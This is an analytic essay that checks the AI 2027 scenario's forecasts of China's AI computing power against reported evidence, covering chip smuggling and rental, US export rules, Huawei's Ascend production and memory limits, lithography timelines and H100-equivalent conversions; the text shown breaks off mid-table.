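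Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that owns data centers in Southeast Asia and rents computing power to Chinese technology companies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it inspected Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly smuggled, but its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

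The Department of Justice (2026) gave a chronology of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The statement mentions no charges in that case, but says prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office.

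Some of Megaspeed's chips may have been smuggled, but the 86,000 that Nvidia found were where they were supposed to be. Chinese customers could use those chips without importing them.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that move from one place to another. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips, install them there and rent them remotely to a customer in Beijing. Rules against military uses and dealings with listed organizations still applied, but an ordinary Chinese internet company could generally use chips it was not allowed to buy.

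Renting chips abroad has advantages over smuggling them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and their owners cannot openly ask Nvidia for support. A renter pays the market rate, and the operator can maintain the machines normally. But the renter depends on a foreign operator and on the American government not restricting the arrangement.

The amount of computing power Chinese companies obtained this way is hard to estimate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS did not quantify it when it restricted the practice. Megaspeed's 86,000 processors give some idea. If they had the same mix of older and newer chips as the missing 50,000, they would amount to about 190,000 H100e, which is close to two-thirds of the scenario's smuggling forecast on Epoch AI's 8-bit measure. Some of those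 chips may have served customers outside China or stood idle, but other companies also rented to Chinese customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's planned cap on chip exports to most of the world, would have limited this business by leaving data centers in places such as Malaysia with fewer chips to rent out. In May 2025, before the main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. The withdrawal, which came a month after AI 2027 was published, removed the most serious planned obstacle to both renting and smuggling chips through third countries.

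### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the main changes.

An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 100 GB300s, far below the tens of thousands of processors in a large AI training cluster. Linked sites count together toward the limit, and the requirement also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later moves to Chinese ones.

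Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one risk losing access to American chips in future, so BIS can pressure an operator even after its chips are installed.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers have to report the shipments. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which had remained on the books since May 2025.

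BIS issued the rule but credited it to the Treasury and the National Security Council in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action on Megaspeed for months, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The article also quotes McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". In their statement, Commerce and Justice defend the investigation, and House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled it.

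The change is large on paper, but its effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how well it can identify who uses a data center. A license requirement based on what an exporter "knows" gives less protection if operators hide their customers. The rule could also increase smuggling, since Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will still want the computing power.

### Location checks and the agency's resources

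Congress is considering a different remedy for smuggling. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips are still where they should be. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, declarations by the company, or signals from the chips.

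A signal-based check could have a computer at a known location send a message to the chip and measure how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Using several computers can narrow the area further. In many cases this would be enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country.

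The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said the representatives never put it in writing.

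The bill may be weaker than its purpose suggests. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method and take up to a year to impose it. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro indictment supports the point, since the defendants allegedly prepared for inspections.

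On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed before joining the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither chamber had passed the final package by 4 December. If the Chip Security Act becomes law that month with its one-year deadline intact, its checks might not begin until December 2027. They would not affect chips already in China or rented chips, which are in their declared location.

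BIS had a budget of only about $191 million a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and several hundred employees to license and police exports of every kind. The servers in the Supermicro case alone cost about 13 times that annual budget. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) similarly compares the agency's funding with the value of the chips in four federal cases. But a shortage of money does not explain everything. BIS was already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and if Bessent's account is right, the Commerce Department's leaders chose the later delay.

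### Whether enforcement was poor

The prediction of poor enforcement held through 2025. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers had by then supplied more than half as much computing power as China had legally imported or made itself. The publicly alleged cases alone add up to about a quarter as much. Huawei also evaded the controls by obtaining chip components from TSMC through front companies.

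Smuggling in 2026 is harder to assess. Prosecutors brought much bigger cases than before, and Epoch AI thinks disrupting several large operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips. But the two largest cases concern chips that left legitimate suppliers in 2025 or earlier, so the charges came after most of the damage was done. Smuggled chips can also keep running for years after the smugglers are arrested. There is no good evidence that enforcement had become effective by mid-2026, the date of the scenario's main claims about China.

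Dean, who wrote the scenario's compute supplement, expected poor enforcement to last until the end of 2027. That could still happen, but it looks less likely than it did a year ago. The November rule came nine months before the tightening that AI 2027 describes for August 2027, and Congress may soon add more restrictions. The Commerce Department could still enforce them half-heartedly, especially while the administration is bargaining with Beijing.

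### Whether the scenario gave renting enough weight

Dean's supplement accounted for renting by crediting China with half of the computing power owned outside the United States and China. At the end of 2024, that half was roughly 380,000 H100e, almost a third of the computing power it assigned to China. Megaspeed's 190,000 or so makes that figure believable, although Megaspeed's number is from a year later and Dean's figure includes smuggled chips as well as rented ones.

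Dean also expected the business to grow more slowly than the rest of the market, with these foreign owners' share of the world's computing power falling from 9% to 5% by the end of 2027. If Chinese users still had half of that share, they would have 2.5 million H100e. The supplement therefore gave renting a substantial role, but never separated it from smuggling.

The story itself omits rented chips and counts all of China's 3 million H100e as inside the country. That matters for the plot because Beijing cannot pool rented chips the way it can pool its own. It cannot move a Malaysian company's servers to the Tianwan nuclear plant, or easily cut them off from outside networks to protect stolen weights. Washington also has more influence over rented chips than over smuggled ones, because a foreign company that rents out chips and wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to obey American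 rules.

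## Chinese-made AI chips

In the scenario, Huawei adds more to China's computing power than smuggling and legal imports combined. *AI 2027* predicted that Huawei would make two million Ascend 910C chips in the year to mid-2026, equivalent to 800,000 H100s. It put Chinese chips about three years behind the best American ones. In a later discussion, a member of the scenario's team gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030, partly because China might by then have its own tools for making the most advanced chips.

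The production forecast is inconsistent. It equates two million chips with 800,000 H100e, or 0.4 H100e per chip. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 910C's speed as 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's is 989 trillion, so a 910C equals 0.76 H100e, and two million of them equal 1.5 million H100e. The figure of 0.4 fits the older and weaker 910B. The scenario's team may have lowered the figure because Ascend chips do worse in practice than on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, which would still give 1.2 million H100e. The forecasts of chip production and computing power therefore need to be checked separately.

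### Design

Huawei designs its chips around the parts it can get. The 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has eight stacks of HBM and two large logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two smaller dies and comes in two versions with different memory.

The two versions suit different stages of running a language model. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. In the next stage, decode, it generates the answer about a word at a time and must reread the model's weights from memory at every step. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has fast memory for decode.

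| Chip | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Main Huawei chip of 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | In mass production by early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Due in late 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | From 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | From 2025 |

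The 950 has less processing power than the chip it replaces. McGuire suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier Ascend dies. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's output, Epoch AI attributes the 950's smaller dies to an effort to get more working chips from each wafer. Both explanations assume that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has trouble making large dies.

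### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei obtained TSMC dies through front companies, including Sophgo, a Chinese firm. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities, and maintains that it complied with the rules.

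Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by about June 2026, after which Huawei would depend on SMIC. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the dies on SMIC's 7-nanometer wafers work, compared with about 90% at TSMC. (The "7-nanometer" label names a generation of manufacturing technology, which TSMC brought into production in 2018.)

Die size matters so much because of defects. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those dies worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with about 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would yield more than three times as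 many working dies for the 950 as for the 910C.

SMIC probably has enough capacity to make Huawei's AI chips, even with poor yields. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If it used all of them for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors, but Huawei's AI chips would take up only a small part of its capacity. Huawei is also building its own factories.

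### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Three companies outside China make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung sent seven million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate China accumulated 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

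Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million of these stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks, and that one in five chips fails during packaging. On those assumptions, Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025. Epoch adds another 150,000 chips for HBM smuggled in 2025, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It infers the smuggled quantities from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

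Huawei therefore needs a Chinese supplier, most obviously CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will increase the number of HBM wafers it starts each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Finished chips follow about five months after the wafers are started, so most of this increase comes too late for 2026.

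Accounts of CXMT's progress conflict. Futurum's consultancy report *Escape Velocity* describes CXMT as shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, which SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. That would put China one generation behind. But Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November, and that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A design would not end the shortage, because a company would still have to manufacture the stacks.

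Huawei's 950PR appears to avoid the problem by using something like LPDDR, the memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. As a result, it has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch AI infers the memory type from the chip's specifications and a purported photograph.

### Packaging

Packaging joins the logic dies and memory on a silicon base with very fine wiring. A failure at this stage can waste good dies and scarce HBM. Packaging does not currently seem to be limiting production, and Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience with simpler forms.

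Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next manufacturing process fits only about 20% more transistors in a given area, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Later, Huawei wants to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not expect to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack logic in 2028, using much denser dies from TSMC.

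### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, announced a week after AI 2027 came out, connects 384 910C chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 Blackwell B200s in one rack. The Huawei system is about 1.8 times as fast on 16-bit arithmetic but uses more than five times as many chips.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, is meant to connect 8,192 Ascend 950s, or about 4,100 H100e. In the CloudMatrix, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot maintain this across 8,192 chips, so it groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024. Data traveling between distant chips shares connections and may be delayed. The system could work well if software keeps most traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell whether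 it does.

These systems do not ease the chip shortage. If Huawei put every 950 chip in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 into Atlas 950 systems, it would fill about 130. McGuire calculated that even with very high production, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make nearly 300,000 of its racks. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September 2026 that it could not meet demand.

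### How many chips Huawei made

Estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of four for 2025 and by even more for 2026.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | None given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

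(The Commerce Department's figure is for all Chinese AI chips.)

The higher estimates for 2025 seem more accurate. The Commerce Department published its number halfway through the year, and the stocks of foreign dies and memory were enough to make several times that many chips. McGuire presented 800,000 as a deliberately extreme case, double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier. McGuire also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but may have confused it with SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

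The disagreement about 2026 is mostly about memory. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips consist of:

- 750,000 950PRs with slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled and smuggled HBM
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is just below the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues expected. But they thought Huawei would have almost no foreign HBM left. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, though Huawei used it in the 950PR.

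The researcher Erich Grunewald, whose forecast also falls at the low end, expected China to acquire computing power equal to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with about a quarter coming from Huawei's domestically produced chips. At 2.5 H100e per B300, Huawei's share is 200,000 H100e, or roughly 260,000 910Cs. Grunewald identified HBM as the likely bottleneck and counted Ascends with illegally obtained foreign dies separately.

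Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Huawei's expected revenue fits that number less well. The $12 billion reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* works out to only $8,000 per chip, while the older 910B sold for around $16,000 and Epoch assumes $20,000 for a 950DT. This may be because Huawei keeps many chips for its own cloud business or sells the 950PR cheaply, but the 1.5 million figure could also be too high.

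If Epoch AI is right, Huawei's 2026 production amounts to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Based on the mix of chips that Patel and colleagues report, its 2025 production was about 550,000 H100e. Adding half of each year's production gives about 1.15 million chips, or 720,000 H100e, for the scenario's year. The true figure is probably nearer 640,000 H100e, because the 950DTs weren't due until the end of 2026. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at 80%, so including other companies such as Cambricon would bring the total to about 800,000 H100e.

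The production forecast was partly right. Huawei made far fewer than two million 910Cs, but China produced about as much computing power as AI 2027 predicted. The match was partly luck, because the scenario overestimated the number of chips and underestimated the power of each.

Many of these chips also contained more foreign parts than the forecast implies. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory. The weak enforcement that let smugglers bring in Nvidia's chips also let Huawei obtain foreign parts for much of its production.

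### Whether the chips are three years behind

The gap depends on the precision of the arithmetic. On 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's B200 is about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. On 4-bit numbers, which the newest chips can use to run models, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950. McGuire expects the best American chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027.

The gap is more stable when measured in years. The Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970 to match Nvidia's B200, a late-2024 chip, in late 2028. It expects the lag to be three to four years until at least 2030.

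Peddie reports that Huawei has since split the Ascend 960 into two chips and will release the training chip three quarters early, in early 2027. If that chip performs as planned, it will roughly match Nvidia's H100 in arithmetic more than four years after the H100 appeared. AI 2027's estimate of about three years was roughly right, though it slightly understated China's lag.

### What the chips have been used for

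Chinese companies have mostly used Huawei's chips to run finished models and kept their Nvidia chips for training. ByteDance and Tencent both planned to divide the work this way. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware.

Software is a large part of the reason. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which has been improved for more than 15 years and has a huge number of users. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much newer, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

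Some developers have trained large language models on Chinese chips. The Chinese company iFlytek released Spark 3.5 in January 2024, reportedly the first such model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model, Spark X1, a year later. Huawei has also trained models, but by mid-2025 its published training runs had used only several thousand chips, while the largest American runs used hundreds of thousands. More recently, the Beijing company Z.ai reportedly trained some of its GLM models entirely on Huawei hardware. Such a claim is stronger evidence of the chips' capability if it covers every stage of training and a model close to the frontier, since a small model or a short final stage needs far fewer chips to work together without failures.

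Running models on Ascend chips is easier than training them, and is becoming common. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. DeepSeek serves its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. Huawei has changed the 950's design to run programs written in the style of Nvidia's. According to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei wants Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model.

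Chinese chips are more useful than the failed R2 run suggests, because every Ascend that answers users' questions can free an Nvidia chip for training. AI 2027 acknowledges that older chips are harder to work with, but in its H100e totals it counts a Huawei chip the same as an Nvidia chip of equal nominal speed.

### When China might make its own lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometers or more. The most advanced type, immersion DUV, puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Manufacturers can print still finer patterns by splitting one layer of a chip into several exposures, which is how SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips. The extra steps take time and make errors more likely.

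Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use 13.5-nanometer light and can print much finer patterns in one exposure than deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and none has legally reached China. Chinese chipmakers imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy some immersion models.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, estimates when China could replace both types of machine. It covers only machines in large-scale commercial use, because a working prototype can be many years away from producing chips in volume.

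The forecast uses ASML's history to estimate in two ways when China will commercially produce 5-nanometer chips with its own EUV machines. The first starts from the roughly 23 years between the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's first 5-nanometer chips made with it in 2020. Adding 23 years to the start of China's effort, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 or 2044. The second starts from China's best machine, an EUV prototype reported in 2025 that resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. Those were 12 to 14 years from commercial 5-nanometer production, which gives 2037 to 2039 for China. For immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometer chips, the same methods give 2032 to 2038 and 2033 to 2036.

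Other forecasts are mostly vaguer. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His DUV prediction conflicts with the ASML-based dates, but his EUV prediction may conflict less than it appears to, because ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives proposed that by 2030 China should have a trial 7-nanometer production line using only domestic equipment, which would put large-scale use in the early 2030s.

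A base rate from one company is weak evidence. ASML spent years on approaches that failed, while Chinese developers know which one worked, have hired former ASML employees and can take imported machines apart. They also have heavy state funding and better AI tools than ASML had. But ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and on chipmakers willing to test unfinished machines. Chinese chipmakers have usually avoided domestic lithography machines when they could buy ASML's. SMIC is reportedly testing a less advanced immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company that hopes to mass-produce it as early as 2027. Whether SMIC is willing to use it on production lines will be better evidence of progress than announcements of new prototypes.

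It is too early to judge the expectation that China would not be self-sufficient before about 2030, but it looks likely to hold for EUV. The AI Futures Project's newer dates are several years later than the team member's suggestion that China might master EUV soon after 2030. The expectation is less certain for DUV, which may matter more at first because domestic DUV machines would let China make many more 7-nanometer dies without imported ones.

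### Whether the scenario neglected Chinese production

Soon after AI 2027 came out, some readers objected that its compute supplement ignored Chinese chipmaking. The production section of Dean's supplement models TSMC's wafers and packaging and SK Hynix's memory, but doesn't give similar estimates for SMIC or CXMT. The omission looked worse when Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384 a week after AI 2027's release.

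A member of the team replied that the forecast did count Chinese production, smuggling and legal imports when estimating each country's share of the world's computing power. The team member also argued that the CloudMatrix changed little because it was about half as cost-efficient as American systems and American companies were investing four to five times as much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also argues that China's talent and infrastructure cannot make up for its shortage of computing power.

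The reply is correct about the totals. The footnote that mentions two million 910Cs is in the scenario itself, and the supplement's section on distribution mentions SMIC's growing output. Leaving China out of the production model also makes little difference to the world total. Dean expected the world to produce 25 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is under 4% of that.

But the critics were right that the supplement doesn't explain where two million chips would come from. A model of Chinese production like the one for TSMC would probably have shown that HBM was the bottleneck, since the American controls on it were already four months old. It would also have shown that Huawei was relying on a stock of foreign parts that would soon run out.

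That omission matters more for the scenario's later figures, which imply that China's computing power grows from 3 million H100e in mid-2026 to about 8.3 million in August 2027. At its estimated 2026 rate, Huawei would make about a million H100e in those 14 months, less than a fifth of the increase. More than a quarter of Huawei's 2026 production used stockpiled HBM that it may not be able to replace.

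## How much computing power China has

Smuggled chips, Huawei's chips and legal imports supply half of the computing power that the scenario gives China in mid-2026. The other half is the stock China already had a year earlier. A footnote in *AI 2027* adds up the four numbers:

1,500,000 (held in mid-2025) + 450,000 (smuggled) + 800,000 (made by Huawei) + 250,000 (legally imported) = 3,000,000 H100e

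Each of the last three numbers combines a forecast of how many chips China would get with an assumption about how powerful each chip is, so an error in one can hide an error in the other.

### The conversion rates

The scenario counts a GB300 as 7.5 H100e, which is about right under the export rules' definition of TPP. A B300 performs roughly 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, or 3.8 H100e. A GB300 contains two B300s. On 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, a GB300 is only about 5 H100e. Dean's supplement rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips on 16-bit arithmetic when projecting the world's stock, so the footnote's figure for China's smuggled chips is more generous than the supplement's figures for everyone else's.

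The rate for Huawei's 910C is too low. Its TPP of about 12,000 makes it 0.76 H100e, nearly twice the scenario's 0.4.

The rate for legal chips, 0.25 H100e each, is too high, since an H20 is only 0.15 H100e. The footnote also mentions the B20, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had reportedly planned for China. The scenario's team may have expected it to be faster than the H20, but the export rules left little room for that. A chip of 0.25 H100e has a TPP of about 3,950, so it would have needed a license unless its performance density was below 1.6. That would take almost 2,500 square millimeters of silicon, or about three of the largest dies a factory can print.

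If every chip is rated by its 8-bit performance, the scenario's own chip counts convert to 300,000 H100e from smuggling, 1.52 million from Huawei and 150,000 from legal imports. China would then have had about 3.5 million H100e in mid-2026, or 14% of the scenario's world total.

### Whether the H20 counts at all

The H20 meets neither threshold for AI-relevant compute in Dean's supplement, a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. This matters because, according to ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to 224,000 H100e.

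Many Chinese chips also fall below the TPP threshold of 4,000, which is about 0.25 H100e. By ChinaTalk's figures, the average chip from Alibaba, Baidu or the chip designer Hygon provides only 0.13 to 0.17 H100e. Applying the threshold strictly would remove about 380,000 H100e from ChinaTalk's estimate, or a fifth of its total for computing power inside China.

Leaving out the H20 is reasonable for an estimate of training capacity, but ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Dean's supplement switches to memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI agents a company could run, treating 3.6 terabytes per second as one H100. By that measure, China's H20s equal almost 1.7 million H100s. The same chips could therefore add nothing, 224,000 or almost 1.7 million H100 equivalents to China's total, depending on how they are counted.

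Most published estimates use the middle approach. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, compares chips by their performance in 8-bit arithmetic, as does ChinaTalk. Neither applies Dean's minimum speed.

### ChinaTalk's count

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organizations had access to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The count mostly covers chips acquired up to the end of 2025. It has four parts:

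- Chinese-made chips: 904,000 H100e (560,000 to 1.1 million)
- Legal imports: 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000)
- Smuggled chips: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million)
- Chips rented abroad: 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1.8 million)

About 1.8 million H100e were therefore inside China. Huawei accounts for 700,000 of the Chinese-made total, and nine smaller companies account for the remaining 204,000. Some of the smaller companies sell many weak chips. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, had sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100e.

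The rental figure is the largest of the four and one of the least certain. ChinaTalk's analyst assigned ranges to known projects, then added a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle operates for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) supports the general size of the estimate, arguing that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips would add 56% to the total inside China.

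ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This is unconvincing, because most of the traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data center. A developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and training data and retrieve the results. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

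A companion article in ChinaTalk provides a rough check on the total by estimating how many chips China needs to train its models and serve their users. It finds a minimum of 558,000 H100e, including a training cluster of 128,000, then assumes that the whole fleet runs at 20% of capacity, which gives 2.8 million. ChinaTalk finds the match with the total somewhat encouraging because the two analysts worked separately. But the 2.8 million figure depends heavily on the 20% assumption. It would be 1.9 million at 30% and 3.7 million at 15%.

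The Chinese government's figure for the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 is 1.59 million petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The figure comes from a March 2026 speech on the National Data Administration's website, which another ChinaTalk reader cited. If the government counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese official statistics usually do, this is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. The government's figure may not include smuggled chips, so the agreement could be partly accidental.

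### From the end of 2025 to mid-2026

The scenario's claim is for mid-2026, about six months after these estimates. Working out a comparable figure takes a few more assumptions.

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, is higher than ChinaTalk's and draws on more cases. Using it raises the estimated stock inside China at the end of 2025 to about 2 million H100e. Chinese factories probably supplied about 340,000 of these in the second half of 2025, and smugglers about 240,000 if smuggling was steady through the year. Subtracting both leaves 1.4 million for mid-2025, close to the scenario's starting figure of 1.5 million.

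Going by Huawei's production estimates, Chinese companies made roughly 800,000 H100e in the following year. Estimates of smuggling in the first half of 2026 are mostly guesswork. If it ran at between a quarter of the 2025 pace and the full pace, smugglers brought in 300,000 to 480,000 H100e over the scenario's year. Legal imports added very little because almost no H200s had arrived by then.

| Source | Scenario's chips | Scenario's H100e | H100e at 8-bit ratings | Estimated outcome, H100e |
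|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held in mid-2025 | Not itemized | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Smuggled | 60,000 GB300s | 450,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Chinese-made | 2 million 910Cs | 800,000 | 1,520,000 | 800,000 |
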